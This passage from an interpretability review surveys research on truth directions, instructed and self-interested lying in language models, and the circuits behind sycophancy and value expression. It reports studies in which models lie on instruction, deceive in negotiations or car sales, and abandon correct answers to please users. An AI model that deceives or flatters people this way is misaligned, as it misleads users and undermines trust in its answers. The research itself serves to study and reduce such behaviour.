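Pretraining could plausibly produce a truth signal because true statements in text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that registers whether the text so far is accurate can therefore predict the next tokens better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which then improved its predictions. If large models learn the same way, the truth signal is part of how they predict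 text, which makes it deeply integrated rather than an add-on.

### From facts to other kinds of honesty

Some researchers had found that a truth direction learned from one kind of honesty transferred well to other kinds, while others had found that it didn't transfer at all. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings are right, because a model has truth directions that range from fully general to very specific. They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense (descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct).

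Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four, but failed almost entirely on two other kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to a science question to match the stated opinion of a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score 0 and a probe for meeting the user's expectations would score 1, so a score of about 0.55 means that the probe tracked neither cleanly.

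A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues then extracted five general directions at right angles to one another. After removing these and the directions shared by only some domains, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others.

A classifier can build a general truth signal by adding several narrow signals together, so the joint probe's success does not show that the model itself uses a general one. Ying and colleagues suggest this, and their causal test is consistent with it. They measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and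 a test of factual questions favors directions taken from factual data.

Post-training also changes how the kinds of honesty relate to each other. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training can therefore leave the direction for plain facts unchanged while making the representation of sycophantic lying less aligned with it.

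### Steering answers through a few heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models answer more truthfully by changing a small share of their attention heads. They trained one probe for each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 percent. They selected the top 48 and shifted the output of each one as the model wrote:

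new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the head's direction from false toward true answers, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. In Alpaca, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B, the method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. In LLaMA-7B, shifting only the selected heads worked better than shifting every head. Too strong a shift made the model answer "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative.

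This experiment measures correct answers, so it cannot show whether the intervention improved the model's access to knowledge or its willingness to state it. The choice of heads may also matter less than it appears, since Wang and Veitch (discussed in the previous section) found that randomly chosen heads often did as well once they optimized the edit. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA fall close to chance on other tasks, although the intervention itself brought modest gains on three other benchmarks.

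Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, came closer to isolating whether a model's output matches what it represents as true. They chose easy statements and told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about them. With the prompts that worked best, its accuracy fell below 5 percent, far under the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it must have computed the right answer and reversed it. Probes showed this reversal in the model's representations of truth, which were similar under honest and lying prompts in the earlier layers but pointed in nearly opposite directions after about layer 23.

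The researchers then patched activations from an honest run into a lying run. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. Next, they left out one head at a time, using 50 statements about science, and found 46 heads whose omission made the patch less effective. Those 46 are 0.9 percent of the model's heads, and patching them alone worked better than patching all five layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after patching the same heads on other topics.

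| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts (used for selection) | 96.2 | 83.0 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 72.1 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 68.8 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 63.5 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 46.0 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 40.2 |

The patch clearly carries over, but unevenly, and on the last two topics the model still answered below chance.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found an even smaller set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set attention heads to zero one at a time, each time choosing the head that most reduced lying given those already removed. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked normally and almost always got wrong when told to lie. With 12 of its 1,024 heads set to zero, the model gave false answers about as rarely when told to lie as it did by honest mistake.

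The twelve components are a bottleneck within a larger mechanism. The same experiments showed that lying also depends on MLP layers in the first half of the network, at the fixed template tokens between the question and the answer. Zeroing a few of those layers often made the model tell the truth, but had much less effect when it was already answering honestly. A later attention step, around layer 13, reads the result from those tokens.

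Huan and colleagues also steered the model along a lying direction in layers 10 to 15. The model then answered honestly 60 percent of the time when instructed to lie, up from 20 percent, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 61.3 to 59.7 percent.

The truth signal comes from pretraining and applies across many topics, but changing about 1 percent of a model's heads can determine whether its answers follow it. As with refusal, the concentration is in the step between recognition and response. Pandey (2026) reports in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that many of the heads involved in lying are also involved in sycophancy.

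### Honesty or obedience

In both studies of instructed lying, the user asked for a false answer and received one, so nobody was deceived. Marks and Tegmark treat such cases as compliance and exclude them from their definition of truth. If they are right, we learn from the 46 heads and the 12 heads how a model carries out an instruction, but very little about whether it is honest.

Comparisons between models support this objection. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97 percent under truthful instructions to 10 percent under deceptive ones, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 96 to 92. Weaker instruction-following is a likelier explanation for Mistral's small drop than greater honesty. Campbell and colleagues likewise had trouble getting smaller Llama 2 models to lie.

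The internal reversal is not specific to lying either. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tracked the truth direction through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model was told to lie, this direction began to turn away from its honest counterpart at around layer 9 and ended up nearly opposite. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads reproduced most of this effect. When they asked the model where an object was from another person's point of view, the direction for left and right turned in the same way. They did not repeat the patching for this spatial task, so different heads may be responsible there, but reversing an answer looks like a general skill that the model uses when it lies.

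Lies that nobody requests are a better test. Yang and colleagues gave the model roles such as a salesperson working for commission. A classifier trained on instructed lying could tell lies from honest answers in these roles with 68 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 33 percent, and a classifier trained on the roles reached 82 percent. Instructed and self-interested lying therefore have something in common inside the model, so obedience cannot fully explain the result.

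Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide the strongest causal evidence in *The Point of No Return*. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where a model could gain by deceiving but was not prompted to, including a bluffing card game, a used-car sale and a negotiation over a job offer. They stopped the model's written reasoning after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations to estimate how likely deception was at that point. This let them find the sentence where the likelihood jumped. They then replaced the activations of selected heads during that sentence with activations from an honest continuation of the same text.

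The researchers selected the heads using only the card game, which gave sets of 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of the total. In the other four situations, patching these heads lowered the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77 percent, depending on the model. Patching random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15 percent. In one 7-billion-parameter model, briefly steering along a direction from the card game also reduced actual deception, from 63 to 52 percent on average. Some of the measured deception may be incompetence, because the researchers counted any move off the shortest path in the maze task as deceptive.

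These results concern what models do under temptation, which is much closer to a disposition than labeling statements TRUE or FALSE. But bluffing is part of the card game, and an honest person would bluff there while refusing to hide a car's defects from a buyer. The steering direction came from the game and reduced deception in both settings, so it does not seem to distinguish a permitted bluff from fraud. A model that valued honesty would need to represent that distinction somewhere and act on it, and none of these experiments tested for this.

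## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it would otherwise say something else. It is a good test of the add-on inference because researchers have measured it at each stage of training and traced it to small sets of components.

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as changing an answer because the user stated a belief. A model that would name Canberra as Australia's capital anyway is not being sycophantic when it agrees with a user who says Canberra.

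Sycophancy takes several forms. In capitulation, a model gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects. A model can also endorse a mistaken belief that the user states with the question, or side with the user on a matter of opinion such as politics. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and contrasts both with genuine agreement.

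### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People who compare two answers tend to favor the one that agrees with them, so a model trained to predict their choices overrates agreement, and the assistant learns to agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this amplification but notes that earlier evidence of it was mostly observational.

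Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. Three existing tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, sides with the user's opinion, or protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows sycophancy scores in percent.

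| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
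| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92 percent of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

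The 92 percent figure slightly overstates how much of the sycophancy was in place early. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 on the opinion test, so it makes more sense to count from there. By that measure, OLMo 3 had 29.6 points of sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning and 43.5 at the end, so only 68 percent was in place early. However, most of the later rise came from a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not from preference training. Human preferences could also have shaped the supervised fine-tuning stage indirectly, because other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the text used in it.

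A different test does point to preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimization. Most training pairs at that stage contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became, even when the data looked neutral. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an unsuccessful search for the sycophantic examples in OLMo 3's data. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behavior only slightly. Evidently, post-training can instill a habit even when the data contains no obvious examples of it.

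Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement. They point out that a rate of changed answers mixes two things, how strongly a suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measured both on multiple-choice questions:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

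push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

In a hypothetical example, a base model's answer has a lead of 1, its assistant's answer has a lead of 5, and a user's suggestion reduces each lead by 2. The base model changes its answer because its lead falls to −1, while the assistant keeps its answer with a lead of 3. Counting changed answers would make the assistant look less sycophantic, even though the suggestion moved both models equally. Post-training did in fact increase the typical lead two- to twentyfold.

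Yao and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and found two behaviors with different origins. One was deference to claims placed in the prompt, which every base model already showed. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In ten such comparisons between sources and wordings for each family and dataset, the base model and its finished assistant agreed on which had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference is very shallow, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no reason to choose B but had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

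Capitulation came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their answers. The finished assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the model capitulated most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training. When the user named another answer instead of just objecting, the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up even their firmest answers every time.

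This distinction explains several results that otherwise seem to conflict. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested models with prompts that contained arguments for a wrong answer from three other AI models. Base models gave in at least as often as their assistant versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, as expected if deference to the prompt comes from pretraining. The high scores of base models in the rebuttal test used by Yang and colleagues are harder to explain, but those rebuttals escalated and could include arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 was built, switched its answer on about half of the questions when the user named an alternative. Base models mainly lack a readiness to give way to a bare objection.

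Sycophancy therefore has no single origin to infer from its concentration in a few components. If it were concentrated only when it came from post-training, that would support inferring that a concentrated behavior is an add-on.

### The heads that register an error

Pandey asked whether a sycophantic model fails to notice that the user is wrong, or notices and agrees anyway. The study covers twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user says what they believe the answer to a trivia question is, rightly or wrongly, and asks the model to confirm it. In the judging task, the model judges whether a plain statement is true or false. The two tasks use different trivia, so shared subject matter cannot explain any similarity between them.

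For each task, Pandey ranked every attention head by how much its contribution to the residual stream depended on whether the claim was correct:

score = length of [mean output for wrong claims − mean output for right claims]

If a head writes (3, 1) on average for wrong claims and (0, −3) for right ones, the difference is (3, 4), and the head's score is the length of that difference, 5. In a model with N heads, Pandey took the √N highest-scoring heads for each task, rounded up, because two random sets of that size would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15, and 13 heads were on both. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent. The overlap was much smaller for tasks unrelated to correctness, such as judging sentiment.

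Connections between attention heads showed the same pattern. Pandey used patching to trace 275 of them in Gemma-2-2B, and their effects on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on judging statements. The result was similar in Phi-4, a model from another company.

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often the model agreed with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent. Its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge, and that sycophantic models detect the error but agree anyway.

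These heads were among the highest-scoring for judging statements, yet the model judged statements just as well without them. This can happen because the score measures how much a head's output varies with correctness, not whether the model depends on that output. Gemma presumably has other ways to judge whether a statement is true but relies on these heads to contradict a user.

The heads' role also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false belief in the test, and silencing its 25 shared heads made it agree 61 points less often, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy in judging statements was 50 percent before and after, the level expected from guessing, so that test could not have detected damage. The overlap also depends on the method. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, the two lists of 15 shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B,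 and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Agreement on opinions used many of the same heads in the five models where Pandey tested it. For opinions, however, the heads wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, and silencing them had small effects that differed in sign between models. The heads on the list are therefore shared components that carry different signals, rather than parts dedicated to sycophancy.

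Some of this structure exists before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks shared 7 of their top 15 heads. That is 10.5 times the overlap expected by chance, close to the 10.2 times in the tuned version. Pandey infers that alignment strengthens an existing structure. This result comes from one small model, and as the evidence on refusal showed, a recent Qwen base model may already have been trained on assistant-style text.

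### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

Meta made Llama-3.3-70B by applying new post-training to the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B. The update reduced agreement with false beliefs from 39 to 3.5 percent, but the overlap between the top 72 heads for the two tasks hardly changed, from 57 heads before the update to 51 after it.

Pandey then erased a direction from each model's activations. Pandey calls it the sycophancy direction, but it separates prompts where the user is wrong from prompts where the user is right, so it works more like a signal that the user is mistaken. Erasing it raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1, to about 50 percent, and by 27 points in Llama-3.3, to about 30 percent. The updated model, Llama-3.3, evidently depends more on this signal when it disagrees with a user.

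Pandey describes the update as masking the circuit without removing it, which suggests a hidden defect. But the circuit that persisted detects errors, and an honest model needs to do that. An equally good reading is that the new post-training taught the model to act on something it already represented. The distinction between recognition and response applies here as it did to refusal, since the model's recognition of errors stayed largely the same while its response changed greatly.

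Other training runs support this reading. The post-training that turned Mistral-7B into the chat model Zephyr made sycophancy 3.6 times as common but barely changed the similarity between the two head rankings. Pandey also trained two models to contradict mistaken users. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B, but a classifier trained to detect mistaken users still detected false statements about as well as before. Its performance also hardly changed in a control run that randomly shuffled the preferred and rejected answers.

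The heads persisted both when sycophancy became rarer and when it became more common, so their persistence is weak evidence of how sycophantic a model is. But because they persist, someone with access to the weights can bring much of the behavior back, as they can with the compliance that refusal training suppresses.

### Concentration and model size

In small models, removing the shared heads has a clear effect. When Pandey replaced their outputs with averages in Mistral-7B, the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing shifted by 12.9 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for random heads. But in Llama-3.1-70B, doing the same to all 57 shared heads changed the rate of sycophancy by only 3.5 points, indistinguishable from the effect of random heads.

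Yet the heads still carried a usable signal at 70 billion parameters. Copying their activations from a run with a correct user into a run with a mistaken one recovered 13.1 percent of the difference between the runs, compared with 0.7 percent for random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. The shared heads can influence the answer without being necessary for it, as with two heads combined by a maximum.

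A separate measurement fits this explanation. Pandey decoded the model's leading answer at each layer and compared trials where the model agreed with a mistaken user to trials where it did not. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two sets of trials peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, then shrank to less than half that size by the end. Mistral-7B had a similar late reversal. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, and there was no identifiable point at which something overrode the correct answer.

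The contrast between small and large models may still be exaggerated. Removing the top √N heads removes about 1/√N of the total, a share that falls as models grow. Pandey removed 6.3 percent of the heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 1.1 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. The estimate for the larger model is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17 points. The method of removal matters too. In Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages raised sycophancy by 3 points, but setting them to zero shifted the model's preference by 4.6 logits (units of log-odds), compared with 0.17 for other heads with outputs of similar size.

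Even with these reservations, the pattern is a problem for treating concentration as a sign of an add-on. Nobody has suggested that sycophancy is an add-on in a model with 2 billion parameters and becomes integrated at 70 billion. Larger models have more components that can contribute to the behavior. A likelihood ratio estimated from small models would therefore not apply to large ones, and most experiments on individual heads and weights in this debate used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

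Model size seems to affect how concentrated a behavior is in attention heads more than how concentrated it is in directions. Erasing a single direction still raised sycophancy by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, and Arditi and colleagues found effective refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. As a model grows, a behavior can therefore become less concentrated in heads while remaining concentrated in a single direction.

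### Rival locations

Other researchers have found sycophancy in different places. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) measured how often Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B changed a correct TruthfulQA answer to a wrong one after the user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained classifiers to recognize sycophantic replies from activations throughout the network. In Gemma, the classifiers reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3 percent on MLP layers, so the information was available almost everywhere. Among attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers carried it clearly.

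Steering worked best through those heads. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned after the user's challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Learned direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Learned direction in an MLP layer | 43.9 | 44.4 |
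| Learned direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The gap between classification and steering shows that a component can contain nearly perfect information about a behavior and still be a poor place to control it. The effect of steering in Gemma was also modest. The steered model often kept its apology and changed only what followed. For example, when a user doubted its correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, it replied that the user was "absolutely correct to question me" and then repeated the answer.

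Genadi and colleagues compared these heads with the ones that Li, Patel and colleagues' method selects for truthfulness. About a third of the top 32 were the same, and the directions in the heads were weakly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. Steering for truthfulness made answers more accurate, but the model gave in to pressure just as often. The researchers conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

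Pandey attributes the smaller overlap to differences in prompt format and to the use of trained classifiers, which pick up details specific to each task. These may explain part of it, but the two studies also examined different behaviors. Pandey's users stated a false belief at the outset, while Genadi and colleagues' users challenged an answer already given. Yao and colleagues traced these two behaviors mainly to different stages of training, yet in small models both could be controlled through a small share of attention heads. If Yao and colleagues are right, finding such heads gives almost no evidence about which stage of training produced a behavior.

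Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, a 2026 workshop paper, traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix responds to one input pattern v by writing one output pattern u, with strength σ. Weakening the strongest part reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The intervention failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure from the weights alone, because no part of the relevant matrices stood out enough.

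Being able to predict where the edit would fail does not show that the matrix is devoted to sycophancy, because the strongest part of an MLP matrix is likely to affect much of what a model does. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that aggressive weakening harmed other abilities, although milder weakening in one small Gemma model both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. The harm from aggressive weakening suggests that other abilities also depend on the component, so it is not detachable.

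Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They presented Gemma-2-9B with 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to act out one of three personas: a warm one that wants harmony, a flattering one that wants approval, and an anxious one that avoids conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but from layer 14 onward the model's activations separated the personas perfectly. Some of that separation must come from the instructions. When the model was given no persona, a classifier could still distinguish situations designed to evoke the three motives with 96.7 percent accuracy, although those situations also differed in wording.

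For each mode, Jain and colleagues found eight directions that summarized how activations differed from a neutral run. Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the effect for the flattering mode, 86 percent for the warm mode, and 40 percent for the conflict-avoiding mode. However, removing the directions from a sycophantic run caused less than 7 percent as much disruption as removing the whole layer's activations. The flattering mode was the most compact of the three, yet no attention head was specific to it. They conclude that a compact representation can sit on top of distributed computation.

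This is good evidence that a small representation does not imply a small mechanism. The evidence that the directions are unnecessary is weaker, because the researchers removed them at only one layer and only at the last token. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer and token, which leaves a model far fewer ways to recover the signal.

### Can they all be right?

Mostly, yes. The studies put models in different situations and asked different causal questions:

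| Study | Situation | Location | What the intervention showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | User states a false belief | Heads shared with judging statements | Needed in some small models, sufficient for part of the effect at 70B |
| Genadi and colleagues | User doubts a correct answer | A few middle-layer heads | Best place to steer |
| Noël | User states a contrary belief | One MLP matrix | Editing it changes the behavior |
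| Jain and colleagues | Social pressure, with assigned personas | Few directions, many heads | Directions sufficient for two modes, little affected by removal at one point |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Other models endorse a wrong answer | Attention in layers 14 to 18 | Patching restores the correct answer |

Sycophancy, like factual recall, can be controlled from several places in a model. *A Few Bad Neurons* adds another, reducing sycophancy by retraining only the 3 percent of MLP neurons most predictive of it. Wang and Veitch's success with random heads shows that such control may establish little.

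The sharpest apparent conflict is between Noël's MLP matrix and Kumarappan and Mujoo's results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the full state from a run without pressure into a run with it, which restored almost 97 percent of the correct answer's lost probability at layer 18 or later. When they patched attention and MLP contributions separately in layers 14 to 18, attention had a clear effect, but they detected none from the MLP layers.

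Patching, though, can only reveal components that behave differently in the two runs. It would miss an MLP matrix that does the same thing with or without pressure, even if weakening that matrix could change the answer. Noël's matrix might also lie outside the layers that Kumarappan and Mujoo examined individually. Mistral-7B-v0.3 provides a partial check, because the attention result held there in the same layers even though Noël's edit failed. So attention layers can carry the pressure in a model that has no dominant MLP matrix to edit.

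These locations may not fully account for sycophancy in models that reason before answering. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that classifiers predicted sycophancy from activations at the end of the prompt with only 55 to 68 percent accuracy, which rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as the reasoning went on. An experiment that examines only the token before the answer would miss how the model reached that answer.

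### Refusal and sycophancy by layer

An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that late training does not necessarily change late layers, so a behavior's depth in the network may not reveal its origin. The experiment used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected refusal and sycophancy. The refusal features had their strongest effect at layer 11 of 32, and the sycophancy features at layer 18. The two sets shared no features at any layer.

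The absence of shared features is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a handful of features qualified for either behavior at any layer, and the prompts for the two behaviors had little in common. The difference in depth is better supported. It agrees with Kumarappan and Mujoo's layers 14 to 18, and with the earlier finding that the most effective refusal direction in this model is at layer 12.

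The sycophancy prompts in this experiment were much like Kumarappan and Mujoo's and included a claim that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. Base models already give in to that kind of pressure, but this model's refusal direction was mostly new after post-training. Sycophancy therefore originated earlier in training than refusal, though it appears later in the network.

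## General values and political leaning

Refusal, lying and flattery are single behaviors. Other researchers have looked inside models for traits closer to what people call values, such as general honesty, the weight a model gives to tradition or achievement, and its political leaning.

### Value heads

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026), Ma, Jiang and colleagues searched for attention heads tied to harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They studied six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each quality, they gave a model questions with good and bad answers, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a simple classifier on each head. They scored each head by its classifier's accuracy on new examples. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 percent of heads scored above 0.8 for harmlessness,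 honesty, helpfulness or coherence.

To test whether high-scoring heads affect behavior, the researchers reduced those heads' outputs to a thousandth of their normal size. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that another model judged to have each quality.

| Quality | Intact | Top 10% of heads masked | Top 15% masked | Random 15% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
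| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. But 15 percent of this model's heads, about 154, is far more than the 3 percent that makes the values look sparse. Masking the top 10 percent lowered helpfulness by 0.14, and masking the next 5 percent lowered it by another 0.37. If the value depended on a few specialized heads, masking the highest-ranked ones should have caused most of the loss, unless other heads were compensating for them.

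The results also vary with the test set and with the rule for which ratings count as bad. Masking the harmlessness heads of Yi-1.5-9B did clearly more damage than masking random heads on one set of harmful requests, but no more on the other. When the rating rule was changed slightly, the new ranking of coherence heads correlated only weakly with the original (0.24), and masking the new top heads did not reduce coherence at all.

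It is hard to tell how much masking damaged the models' other abilities. Ma and colleagues report that it left their ability to predict ordinary text unchanged to two decimal places. They report the same for random masking, even though that had lowered Llama's honesty score by a third. Such a large intervention is very unlikely to have no measurable effect, so the masking may not have been active during this check.

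Ma and colleagues suggest that the specialization is intrinsic to language models, because models from the same family have similar patterns of heads. But such models usually share much of their pretraining data and their post-training recipe, so the similarity could come from either stage. The study did not score the same heads in base models, which would test the claim. It also applied the classifiers to answers the models had not written, so a high score shows that a head registers whether an answer is harmless, but does not show that the model prefers harmless answers.

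The stance a model takes on contested questions depends heavily on post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on different datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. These stances therefore did not come from the base model alone, though a head that registers harmlessness could still come from pretraining.

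### Values expressed freely and on request

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) use "intrinsic" differently, for the values a model expresses when no prompt asks for them. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same parts when a prompt does ask. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which he arranged in a circle. Benevolence (care for the people close to you) is next to universalism (care for all people and nature), and achievement (personal success) is on the opposite side.

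The researchers gave models about 26,000 real user questions, both with an empty system prompt and with one naming a value to prioritize. Another model judged which answers expressed the value. For each value and condition, the researchers averaged *h* over the tokens of each answer and computed a difference-of-means direction between answers that expressed the value and those that did not.

They then split each pair of intrinsic and prompted directions into a shared axis and a difference axis. For example, if the intrinsic direction were (3, 1) and the prompted one (3, −1), the shared axis would run along the first entry and the difference axis along the second. Every MLP neuron writes along a fixed vector, so they could sort neurons the same way. Some neurons lined up with the shared axis, and others belonged to only one of the two mechanisms. Amplifying either kind made models express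 the value more, and the shared neurons often had the larger effect.

On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, given in five languages, adding the intrinsic direction to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the score for the target value by 1.74 points on average. Removing the part of that direction that lay along the prompted direction reduced the gain to 0.47. Removing the part of the prompted direction that lay along the intrinsic one had a smaller effect, reducing its gain from 2.21 to 1.62. In free-form answers, both directions lost about half their effect after these removals.

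The shared axes also reflect how values relate to one another. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared axes, and the values were arranged roughly as in Schwartz's circle. The difference axes did not form a circle.

If post-training had built separate parts for a model's own benevolence, someone could delete them and the model could still play a benevolent character. Because the parts are shared, deleting them would probably damage both the model's own benevolence and its ability to play the character. Judged by this collateral damage, these values look partly integrated. The evidence is indirect, since the main experiments strengthened the shared parts rather than removing them.

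But sharing also makes it harder to treat these parts as the model's own values. An actor would use the same understanding of generosity to be generous at home or to play a generous man on stage, so finding that understanding would not show that he is generous. The circle could likewise come from the text the model learned from, because people write about benevolence and universalism in similar ways.

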